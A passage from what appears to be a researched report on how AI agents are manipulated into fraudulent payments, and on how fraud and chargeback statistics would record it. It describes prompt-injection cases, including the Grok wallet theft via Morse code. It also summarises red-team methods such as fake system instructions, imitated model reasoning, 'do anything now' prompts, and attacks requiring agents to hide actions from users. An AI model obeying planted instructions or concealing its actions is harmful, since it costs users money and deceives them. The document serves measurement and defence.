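That is 15% of the models tested, but it doesn't mean that an agent in real use would have a 15% chance of paying. Some models have far more users than others, and newer ones have replaced several of those in the test. The agent also had no spending limit and didn't need anyone's approval. With a product like ChatGPT Wallet, the same model could only have proposed the purchase, and the user could have questioned the $3 charge before approving it.

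Zscaler also found a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. Two of the 26 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted it in some versions of the test, but no model did when the test also included the real site. A shopping agent might likewise be harder to fool if it compares an unfamiliar shop with a known one.

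More typical planted instructions succeed less often. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing instructions. The models obeyed at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept more of the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. One likely reason the fake licence key worked more often is that it looks like a step towards finishing the task, whereas most live instructions order the model to drop it. The two tests also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

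None of this shows that an agent outside the laboratory lost money. The cryptocurrency wallet in the licence-key scam had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless lists financial losses as a result of the two campaigns. Anyone counting victims from that database would include losses that Zscaler did not demonstrate.

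The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that there are none. Someone whose agent pays $3 for a useless key may never notice and probably won't investigate.

In a much larger, well-documented theft in May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, a chatbot with its own account on the social network X. The wallet existed because Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted on X, automatically creates one for every account that interacts with it. The attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok turned it into a transfer command, which Bankr's bot treated as genuine.

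The bot sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000 at the time according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* (2026). The attacker quickly moved the tokens to another wallet and sold them. Bankr confirmed that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the transfer instruction. TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* reports that most of the money was later returned.

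Grok seems to have decoded a message and replied, as chatbots usually do. The loss happened because another program treated its reply as an order to pay. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) names three controls for this weakness: a list of approved recipients, a spending limit and human confirmation. A better model might have refused to pass on the command, but any of these controls could have limited the loss even without that refusal.

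Google's scan could not have picked up this attack because it took place on social media. News coverage, on the other hand, can lead to overcounting. The AI Incident Database collects articles that value this single theft at $150,000 or $200,000, and a careless researcher could count them as several incidents.

Thefts that use fake AI agents should be counted separately from attacks on real agents. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program that poses as an AI trading agent and installs password-stealing software. The victims are people who wanted an agent, so the case provides no evidence about how easily real agents can be fooled.

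### Does money come first?

The Grok theft fits the idea that money draws the first serious attacks. Cryptocurrency transfers are also very hard to reverse, so thieves don't need mules. Herley considers the need for mules the main limit on stealing from banks. On this reasoning, agents that hold cryptocurrency should attract thieves before agents that use cards, because a bank can still block or reverse card payments.

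But thefts of money may just be the first attacks that anyone notices. Cryptocurrency transfers usually appear in a public record, and both the attacker's message and the chatbot's reply were on a social network. The theft of a contract would leave no similar record. We can't tell from a single confirmed theft which kind of attack came first.

Coding agents are the main alternative to shopping agents as an early target. They read documentation written by strangers, install software and run commands, often on a computer that also holds passwords and access keys. A thief can sell these or use them to reach something more valuable. One of Sewani's ten examples was an attempt to make an agent with this kind of access delete files, apparently including backups.

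Developers can also extend coding agents with add-ons from online marketplaces. An add-on may be a better route for attackers than a web page, because the developer has chosen to install it and may give it access to the same files and accounts as the agent. Scans of web pages don't examine these marketplaces, so adversarial pressure there could be higher than in shopping without affecting the figures from Google or from Khodayari and colleagues.

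Security researchers are also interested in agents that do more than shop. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. These results show that such agents are exploitable, but not that criminals were attacking them.

The licence-key scammer targeted coding agents to get money, which makes it hard to treat money and coding agents as alternatives. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. Their names refer to sneaker releases, restaurant bookings, visa applications and photo licensing, among other things. According to SC Media, the sites asked agents for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The same person or group apparently tried one trick on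 many kinds of agent at once, with no sign of starting in shops and moving on later.

The first premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about motives than about sectors. Most instructions planted on the web aren't meant to make money, but the most carefully built ones often are, and the only theft confirmed here was also for money. Thieves can target any agent that can pay or that holds something they can sell, and a coding agent may do both. Someone watching only marketplaces, card payments and ticketing for the first serious attacks would probably have missed the Grok theft and would have been unlikely to notice a $3 charge for a software key.

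## Exploitability and what red-team success rates show

Exploitability, or how likely an attack is to succeed, depends on what the attacker knows about the agent, how much work goes into the attack and how many tries the attacker gets. A success rate published without those details is almost impossible to interpret.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Beam, the company's open AI model. An email or other content contained a fixed message, written as if from the user, that asked the agent to do something such as forward a security code. Beam did what the message asked in 3.1% of episodes. When the company added a short instruction to treat such content as data, the rate fell to 0.3%.

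In a separate test, an automated attacker made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. Few attempts worked, but the attacker eventually got through in most scenarios. Beam's 97% resistance to planted instructions therefore doesn't mean that it usually withstands an attacker who keeps trying.

### One competition, several success rates

In March 2025 Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, opened a month-long Agent Red Teaming challenge. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. They could message an agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

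In one scenario, attackers tried to make a shopping agent buy a gun even though it knew its user was 14. Several methods worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models in the competition. Some attackers wrote fake system instructions. Others imitated the model's private reasoning so that it appeared to have already approved the purchase, or pretended that a new session had begun with different rules.

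The organisers and their staff have described the results of this one competition in very different ways:

| What the figure describes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts | about 3.4% |
| Individual models, from most to least robust | 1.47% to 6.49% |
| Average in a breakdown by type of violation | 12.7% |
| Planted instructions only, in the same breakdown | 27.1% |
| Target behaviours that attackers triggered at least once | 100% |

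The range for individual models comes from Gray Swan. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou gives both the 100% figure and a rate of one violation every 25 chats (4%). These numbers can all be correct because attempts, sessions and behaviours are different units. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts at a behaviour counts as a complete failure in the last row.

The organisers then built a benchmark from the attacks that had worked, keeping up to five for each combination of model and behaviour. One attack per behaviour triggered between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten the rate approached 100% for most models. These rates are much higher than the competition's because the benchmark leaves out failed attempts. It represents an attacker who already has a list of proven attacks, while the competition figures include beginners and people testing ideas.

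### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

A shopper who sees that an agent has bought the wrong thing can complain to the bank, so a careful thief would want the agent to hide what it did. In Gray Swan's next large competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, an attack succeeded only if the agent concealed its actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the first round, in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models over three weeks in late 2025.

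The Arena had 41 scenarios, and every attack had to arrive through content such as an email, a review or a comment in a piece of software. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the same inbox and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave that message out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

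In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply. The reply had to reveal neither the planted instruction nor the action. In some scenarios it also had to mislead the user about what the agent had done.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 8.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, 0.5%. These rates count every attempt, but participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. Even on Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%.

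The concealment rule made success harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those cases also passed the concealment check on its reply, which gives the 8.5% success rate. Only 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it took the harmful action about 2% of the time. The lower figures, which require concealment, are probably a better estimate of the risk from a thief who uses card payments. In a cryptocurrency theft like the one from Grok's wallet, the money is usually gone before anyone reads the reply, so the higher figures, which count every harmful action, are more relevant.

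### Repeated tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 5% after ten tries and 39% after 100. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, the chance is about 59% after ten tries.

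The formula starts from the measured success rate for one try, but real results soon diverge from its predictions as tries increase. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which are well above its rate in the Arena.

| Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
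| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If half of them never break and the other half break on 10% of tries, the average is 5%, and the formula predicts near-certain success after 100 tries. But the attacker would break almost all of the easy half and none of the rest, so the measured rate would level off at about 50%. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty and the tries within each are independent, using the average rate in the formula overestimates success over repeated tries.

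Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why a message failed can write a better one. Several models in the Arena began to fail faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found a good strategy and were reusing it. Over the whole competition, though, successes rose roughly in line with attempts.

Many attacks that had worked once failed when the researchers reran them against the same models. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break, at least half worked again.

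Whether independence matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants the records of one particular hospital needs only one success, so the chance of at least one is the right measure. A thief who plants an instruction on a web page wants as many victims as possible. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying, the thief can expect 50 victims on average, even if the successes cluster. For bulk fraud, the success rate per attempt is more useful than the formula for the chance of at least one success.

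An agent can also withstand a long run of attacks and still be exploitable. Willison (2026) discusses a live AI assistant that had withstood about 6,000 attempts. Zero successes in 6,000 independent attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%, or five victims per 10,000 targets. This bound applies only to attacks of the same quality. Willison warns that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed, and advises against using such agents where an attack could do irreversible damage.

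### What improved during 2026

Gray Swan held further rounds of the Arena in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It built a new benchmark of 37 scenarios from the first half of the year's attacks, using 1,804 that worked on many models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the model failed 0.1% of the time against one attack and 1.0% of the time within 15 attacks. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, failed 6.5% of the time within 15. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other companies' models, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

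The newer Claude models are clearly harder to break with these attacks, but participants wrote the attacks against other models. Anthropic explains that models in the competitions usually score worse because people tailored attacks to them. It leaves those models out of the comparison. The 1.0% therefore measures how well existing attacks work on Fable 5.1. Attackers who spent a few weeks targeting that model would probably do better.

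A change in the benchmark can also look like a change in the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 tries on Gray Swan's test. In the September results, the same model failed 4.8% of the time, most likely because that comparison included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Progress has also been uneven across kinds of work. Within 15 tries, attackers never succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it used software tools directly. They succeeded 0.3% of the time when it was coding and 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, as a person does. The gap was wider for an earlier model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time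 on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%.

This is a concern for shopping because by late November, most of the agent orders that Forter tracks came from agents clicking through ordinary web pages. Results for browsing are more encouraging, as Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own browser agent. A shop can't assume that every customer's agent is as resistant, since many customers use other companies' models.

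TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the figures that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 system card in August. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by an automated red-teamer, but on an average of 3.77% of attacks that arrived through tools or outside content. The second rate is about 75 times the first and is the relevant one for an agent reading product pages.

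The 3.77% and Anthropic's 0.1% aren't directly comparable because the companies used different attacks and scenarios. In a comparison of safety documents from earlier in 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of work and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of work, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. A bank choosing between their agents couldn't have ranked them using the published figures.

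### Airlines, shops and payments

A company that uses an agent for customer service also has to worry about its own customers. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT, a system that plays a dishonest customer. One language model reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that block the customer's request. Another invents a story to get around them, and a third lists facts that the customer shouldn't mention. A fourth then talks to the service agent for up to 30 turns. To cancel a ticket that doesn't allow cancellation, for example, CRAFT might claim to have bought insurance and avoid saying that the customer changed plans. This is close to first-party fraud, except that the customer lies to an agent instead of a bank.

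CRAFT succeeded in 70% of individual runs against an airline agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in 85% of scenarios at least one of four runs succeeded. Its success rate in individual runs was much lower against retail agents, ranging from 2.5% for GPT-4o to 31.7% for Qwen2.5.

The airline and retail scenarios tested different rules, so the results don't show that shops are safer than airlines. The airline agent had to apply detailed conditions about fares, changes and insurance, and could be persuaded to take the customer's word. For retail, the researchers added one simple rule, that the agent must verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive, and gave it a tool for the check. An airline agent might do just as well if it had to run a similar check on every claim about insurance.

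In the airline test, GPT-4o agreed 42.5% of the time when a simulated customer simply asked for something forbidden. CRAFT's planning added 27.5 percentage points. A well-known trick that tells a model it can "do anything now" worked 35% of the time, less often than simply asking. As in Visa's shopping benchmark, a large share of the failures were plain mistakes that an attacker can profit from without any special skill.

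These models are now old, the tests covered only 20 airline and 30 retail scenarios, and CRAFT had the company's full policy. The results on defences may stay relevant for longer. Reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each reply reduced the success rate for a single run. Even with these reminders, CRAFT succeeded more than 80% of the time when given four runs.

To find out whether commerce is easier to exploit than other work, researchers need to attack both with similar effort. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best attempt so far. DTap contains simulated versions of more than 50 services, including PayPal, eBay and Gmail, grouped into 14 domains. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against one agent running on GPT-5.1. The researchers then replayed the finished attacks, unchanged, on eight other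 combinations of models and agent software.

Almost all the agents refused when the researchers asked directly for the harmful actions, but attacks hidden in other material succeeded far more often. The table gives success rates for two of the eight agents in selected domains.

| Domain | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Google's agent kit with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 7.1% | 60.0% |
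| Travel | 11.7% | 84.2% |
| Customer service | 23.4% | 75.1% |
| Legal | 26.6% | 56.3% |
| Medical | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| Coding | 56.0% | 77.9% |
| All 14 domains | 25.2% | 55.7% |

Chen and colleagues report that attacks involving PayPal, online shopping and travel booking worked less often than those involving email, messaging and calendars. They suggest that agents are more careful with sensitive tasks. Finance fits this pattern, with a mean attack success rate of about 34% across all eight agents, compared with 48% in medical services and 53% in legal work. Attacks succeeded more often in medical services than in finance against seven of the eight agents, and more often in legal work than in finance against six. But the pattern isn't universal. The Gemini agent did worst in travel, which was one of the Claude agent's better domains.

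These averages are limited evidence for two reasons. The researchers kept only attacks that had beaten the GPT-5.1 agent, so the success rates don't show whether a good attack took more effort to find for a payment task than for a legal one. They also included attacks through tampered tools and add-ons, which a stranger writing a product review can't use. Against the Gemini agent, tampered add-ons known as skills worked 83.3% of the time, while text planted in places such as emails and reviews worked 26.7% of the time. A domain tested with more tampered add-ons would look weaker for that reason alone.

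The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. With GPT-5.2, hidden attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw, another agent program. A hospital and a shop that run the same model in different software could therefore face quite different risks.

The Arena doesn't settle the question either, because its published success rates are grouped by type of agent, not by sector. It included scenarios from e-commerce, finance and healthcare, but reported only these rates: 4.82% for agents that use tools, 3.13% for those that operate a screen and 2.51% for coding agents. The lower rate for coding may come from the test design, since those scenarios used real transcripts that could resemble the models' safety training.

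There is no good evidence that commerce tasks are easier to exploit when attackers make a similar effort, and finance tasks may be somewhat harder. The case for watching these sectors therefore has to depend on more attackers targeting them. Hospitals also shouldn't assume their own agents are safe just because shopping agents are holding up well. If DTap's averages are roughly right, hospital agents could fail more often against the same effort.

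### Competitors and thieves

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, and say the results don't measure how often real attacks happen. Participants in the Arena could see the whole conversation between the user and the agent up to that point, including which tools the agent had used, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Someone who hides an instruction in a product review knows none of this, and has to write something that works whatever task brings an agent to the page.

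The US standards agency NIST, whose AI centre took part in the research, considers such competitions useful for assessing how secure AI systems are under attack. But the organisers decide how heavily the systems are attacked, so a 0.5% success rate doesn't mean that one email in 200 contains a working attack.

"Upper bound" is a fair description of what attackers know, but real attackers may have more time, money and persistence. The competition lasted three weeks and paid about $86 per participant. The theft from Grok's wallet brought in about 2,000 times as much, and a criminal group expecting that kind of return could rehearse for months.

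Real attackers can also adjust their messages to an agent's replies. Attackers in the Arena couldn't, because the agent had only one turn to respond, but a dishonest seller could exchange messages with a buyer's agent for hours. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested leading closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations, and found that the two methods ranked the models differently. A company that chose its agent from single-prompt results might therefore pick the wrong one for negotiating.

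The average rate may also underestimate how often a skilled thief would succeed. It counts every failed experiment along with the best attacks, and a small number of skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. A thief would experiment beforehand and then use only the attacks that worked. Successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked again at least half the time when the researchers repeated them in the same scenario, about 100 times the average rate of 0.5% for that model. Shoppers give their agents varied instructions, so a reused attack would succeed less often in real use, but it could still do far better than 0.5%.

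On the other hand, red-team competitors face no penalty for failed attempts. Nobody closed their accounts or called the police after a hundred suspicious messages. A customer who tries to cheat an airline's agent can be identified by name and booking number, and may get only a few tries before a person takes over. Someone who plants a malicious web page risks much less, because the failed attempts happen inside other people's agents and the attacker may never hear of them.

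Gray Swan has since opened a three-week bug bounty that targets complete agent products, with Reflection AI among the sponsors. It should give a better idea of how well agents resist attacks in the software customers use. An attack in the bounty still counts as soon as the agent does the wrong thing, whereas a thief also has to get the money past the bank.

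## What fraud losses and chargeback rates record

A successful attack on a shopping agent appears in fraud statistics only if someone notices it, complains, and describes it in a way that leads a bank to record it as fraud. Chargebacks are the most detailed record of these complaints, and each has a stated reason, so they seem like a good place to look for early signs of trouble with agents.

### From a complaint to a statistic

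When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the bank that issued the card chooses a reason code based largely on the cardholder's account of what happened. Suppose a shopper's agent pays $400 for a television, the shop sends an empty box, and the shopper complains to the bank after getting no answer from the shop. The bank files the dispute under one of the card network's codes, such as Visa's 13.1 for goods or services that never arrived. If the shopper instead denies making the purchase, the bank uses a fraud code and also sends the network a fraud report, which is a separate record from the chargeback.

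Disputes can arrive long after the payment. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, in a passage on bankrupt merchants, allows disputes up to 120 days after the last date the cardholder expected to receive the goods or service. Under that rule, if the agent had bought a ticket for a concert on June 12, 2027, the dispute could arrive as late as October 10, more than ten months after the payment. Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight chargebacks, mentions a limit of 540 days for some pre-orders and travel bookings.

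A merchant has 30 days to contest a Visa chargeback, according to the payment company PaymentCloud. The merchant might send delivery records or evidence that the customer bought from it before without complaint. Since April 2026, merchants have also been able to share a standard set of evidence while the customer is still querying the charge. Visa (2026) presents this as a way to reduce first-party fraud.

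If the two sides still disagree, they can ask Visa to rule. Chargeflow puts the fee for a ruling at $600, so a merchant might sensibly drop a dispute over a $400 television even when the customer is lying. An uncontested chargeback is therefore weak evidence that anyone cheated the customer.

Other losses never become chargebacks because the shopper doesn't notice the bad purchase, accepts a refund from the shop, or decides that $3 isn't worth a phone call. The chargeback count therefore misses these real losses and includes false cases from first-party fraud, and nobody knows the size of either error well enough to correct for it.

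### How the card networks count

Card networks watch for merchants with too many disputes and fine them or their banks. Visa (2025) announced it would cut its limit for merchants from 2.2% to 1.5% on April 1, 2026, in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) lists Mastercard's two tiers, which remain in force.

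| Who is monitored | Cases counted | Divided by | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa merchants | Fraud reports plus disputes, remote purchases only | Sales settled that month | 1.5%, and at least 1,500 cases |
| Visa acquirers | The same | The same | 0.5% (above standard) or 0.7% (excessive), and at least 1,500 cases |
| Mastercard merchants, lower tier | Chargebacks | Previous month's sales | 1.5%, and at least 100 chargebacks |
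| Mastercard merchants, higher tier | Chargebacks | Previous month's sales | 3%, and at least 300 chargebacks |

These ratios are easy to misread. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a payment processor's guide, explains that Visa adds together fraud reports, fraud disputes and other disputes, so a purchase that a bank both reports as fraud and charges back as fraud counts twice. If the merchant settles a dispute through Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution, which refunds the customer before a chargeback, the dispute drops out of the ratio but any fraud report stays in.

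A hypothetical shop makes 100,000 remote sales a month. Banks report 600 purchases as fraud and charge back 500 of those, and they file another 400 disputes for other reasons. In total, 1,000 purchases are bad, or 1% of sales. Visa's formula gives 1.5%, exactly at the limit, while Mastercard's current formula, which counts only chargebacks, gives 0.9%. If the shop settled all 900 disputes early, its Visa ratio would fall to 0.6% with no change in what its customers experienced.

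On April 1, 2027, Mastercard will add new categories that count fraud reports plus non-fraud chargebacks. ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard GMAP Compliance for Merchant Portfolios* gives the thresholds as 5% and 50% of the previous month's sales, along with minimum dollar amounts. The invented shop would score 1% on this measure. Mastercard will also begin to monitor individual sellers who share a merchant account, where their payments carry a separate identifier. This should make marketplace data more useful, because a dishonest seller's disputes are currently averaged with those of everyone else on the account.

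Fast growth also distorts chargeback rates, because disputes arrive later than sales. PayPal's *Excessive Chargeback Program* explains that Mastercard currently divides each month's chargebacks by the previous month's sales. Suppose agent purchases double every month, from 2,000 in September to 4,000 in October and 8,000 in November, and 1% of purchases lead to a chargeback two months later. November would have 20 chargebacks, all from September's purchases. Visa's method would divide them by November's purchases and give 0.25%, while Mastercard's would divide them by October's and give 0.5%, although the true rate is 1%.

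If sales then levelled off at 8,000 a month, both ratios would reach 1% in January. Visa's ratio would quadruple in two months even though neither the agents nor the thieves had changed. Analysts can avoid this false alarm by grouping chargebacks by month of purchase, but each group takes months to complete.

### What a deceived agent leaves behind

Under US law, the record of a bad agent purchase depends partly on how the customer paid. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that a customer who gives an agent payment credentials has presumably authorised its transfers, even when the agent exceeds its instructions. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article from another law firm, gives the example of an agent that has to replace a filter and buys the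 wrong one at double the price. The purchase probably doesn't count as unauthorised, because the customer gave the agent access.

Credit card customers can also use Regulation Z to dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin says the merchant usually bears the loss in such cases, and customers who merely dislike what the agent chose have a reason to call it a failed delivery. If a fake shop has already disappeared, its acquirer generally has to cover the refund.

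Visa's rules have mentioned agents since April 2026. According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, they make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a reason code for agent purchases. If a cardholder denies an agent's purchase, the bank uses the same category as for any other remote purchase, as TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* notes.

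The table shows how these rules might apply to some typical cases on a credit card.

| What happened | Likely record |
|---|---|
| A fake shop sends nothing | Dispute: goods never arrived |
| Hidden text makes the agent choose an overpriced television | Ordinary sale, or a dispute over whether the goods were as agreed |
| The agent misunderstands the request and buys the wrong television | The same |
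| The shopper regrets a correct purchase and blames the agent | The same |
| The cardholder denies the purchase, truthfully or not | Fraud report and perhaps a fraud chargeback |
| A coding agent pays $3 for a useless software key | Probably an ordinary sale |

Text planted to mislead an agent, an honest mistake and a dishonest shopper can all lead to the same record. Banks would have trouble telling these cases apart even if they investigated every one. TinyFish finds no standard place in a dispute file for the customer's instructions to the agent or for how the agent interpreted them.

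An agent can make a bad purchase even when nobody deceived it and it followed its instructions. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The booking meets every condition the customer stated, but the ticket is useless. If the customer disputes the charge, the dispute becomes a complaint about the airline, even though the agent made the poor choice.

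A thief can also avoid a dispute record by taking payment outside the card system. Some agents can pay in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website without human involvement and has no chargebacks. If the most profitable attacks moved outside the card system, card disputes could fall while agents lost more money.

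### Why losses don't reveal exploitability

The losses that agents cause are the product of five factors:

loss = agent transactions × attacks per transaction × success rate × value lost per success × share not recovered

The second factor is a measure of adversarial pressure and the third is exploitability. Take a million agent purchases at $218 each, the average agent order in Forter's holiday figures, and assume that victims recover half of what they lose. If attackers reach 2% of purchases and 0.5% of attacks succeed, thieves hit 100 purchases:

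1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 × $218 × 0.5 = $10,900

Now suppose that attackers reach only 0.02% of purchases but half their attacks succeed:

1,000,000 × 0.0002 × 0.5 × $218 × 0.5 = $10,900

Thieves steal from one purchase in 10,000 in both cases, so the losses alone can't distinguish them, even though the second agent is 100 times easier to fool. If attackers began to reach 2% of the second agent's purchases, its losses would rise to about $1.09 million.

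A hospital that wanted to use the same model would care much more about the attack success rate than about the loss, because the loss also depends on the number of attacks per transaction, which is specific to each market. Calculating the success rate from the loss requires measuring the other factors separately. If the agent's provider checked the pages its agents opened and found attacks on 2% of purchases, the success rate would be 0.5%. Red-team results can't simply be used instead, because red-team competitors and thieves use different attacks.

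The factors also affect each other. Thieves attack when they expect a profit, as Florêncio and Herley's model assumes, so an improvement to the agent that halves their success rate may also lead some of them to stop. Losses would then fall by more than half, and anyone who credited the whole fall to the improved agent would overestimate its resistance.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Forter recorded 197-fold growth in agent orders, and losses would rise by the same factor if nothing else changed. Dividing losses by the number of transactions removes the effect of growth, but the result is still the product of pressure and exploitability.

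### Official figures and their denominators

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported £659.5 million in payment fraud losses for the first half of 2026, up 8% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Payments that the customer hadn't approved accounted for £343.5 million. The other £316 million came from authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster persuades the customer to send a bank transfer.

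Whether fraud is getting worse depends on the measure. Losses on unapproved payments fell by 2% and the number of cases fell by 17% to 1.64 million, so the average loss per case rose by about 18%. Losses on bank transfers that customers approved rose by 22%.

Which fraud matters most also depends on whether one counts cases or losses. In 2025, British victims lost £1.28 billion in 4.06 million cases, of which approved transfers accounted for £576.4 million and 248,070 cases (UK Finance, *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, 2026). Approved transfers were therefore 6% of the cases but 45% of the losses.

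UK Finance counts a case only when the fraud succeeds, and it counts each card or account separately, so one person with two stolen cards counts as two cases. Its loss figures are gross, so they include money that banks later recovered and leave out the last factor in the loss formula. Victims often bear much less of the loss than these totals suggest, since banks reimbursed 88% of eligible losses on transfers that victims had approved in the first year of Britain's reimbursement rules.

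The report also includes a partial measure of attempted fraud. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take. The totals include no similar figure for transfers that customers approved. That figure would be harder to produce because a bank can't easily count the customers who nearly believed a scammer.

Card losses are a separate series that overlaps with the British total. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) puts fraud on UK-issued cards at £594.9 million in 2025, including £423.5 million from remote purchases. As in the US figures, an agent's purchase from a fake shop probably wouldn't count as card fraud if the user approved it, and it wouldn't appear among the approved bank transfers either. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports that, according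 to banks, newer scams on ordinary customers are also making it harder to tell authorised from unauthorised fraud.

For the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), EBA (2025), from the European Banking Authority, puts fraud at €4.2 billion in 2024. That is about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or €2 in every €100,000. The low rate is mostly a result of the denominator, which includes very large transfers between businesses. The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* gives separate rates for the first half of 2023:

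| Type of payment | Share of value that was fraudulent | Share of payments that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.031% | 0.015% |
| Electronic money | 0.022% | 0.012% |
| Bank transfers | 0.001% | 0.003% |

The fraud rate was 31 times higher for cards than for bank transfers by value, but only 5 times higher by number of payments. Yet transfers had the higher total value of fraud in 2024, at €2.5 billion compared with €1.3 billion for card payments, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*.

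Even accounts of the same study can differ. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* puts transfer fraud at €2.2 billion and describes that amount as losses. The difference between accounts may be money that banks stopped or recovered after the fraudulent payment. Customers bore about 85% of those losses, mostly because scammers had tricked them into making the payments.

Marketplaces and ticketing don't have their own lines in these headline totals. A forged concert ticket may appear under approved transfers if the fan paid from a bank account. If the fan paid by card, it is more likely to appear as a merchant dispute, and if the fan never reported or disputed it, it won't appear at all. UK Finance wants the government to make marketplaces verify sellers and protect payments, but its totals don't show how much of the loss began on a marketplace. Two of the three sectors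 in the early-warning argument therefore have no official rate to watch.

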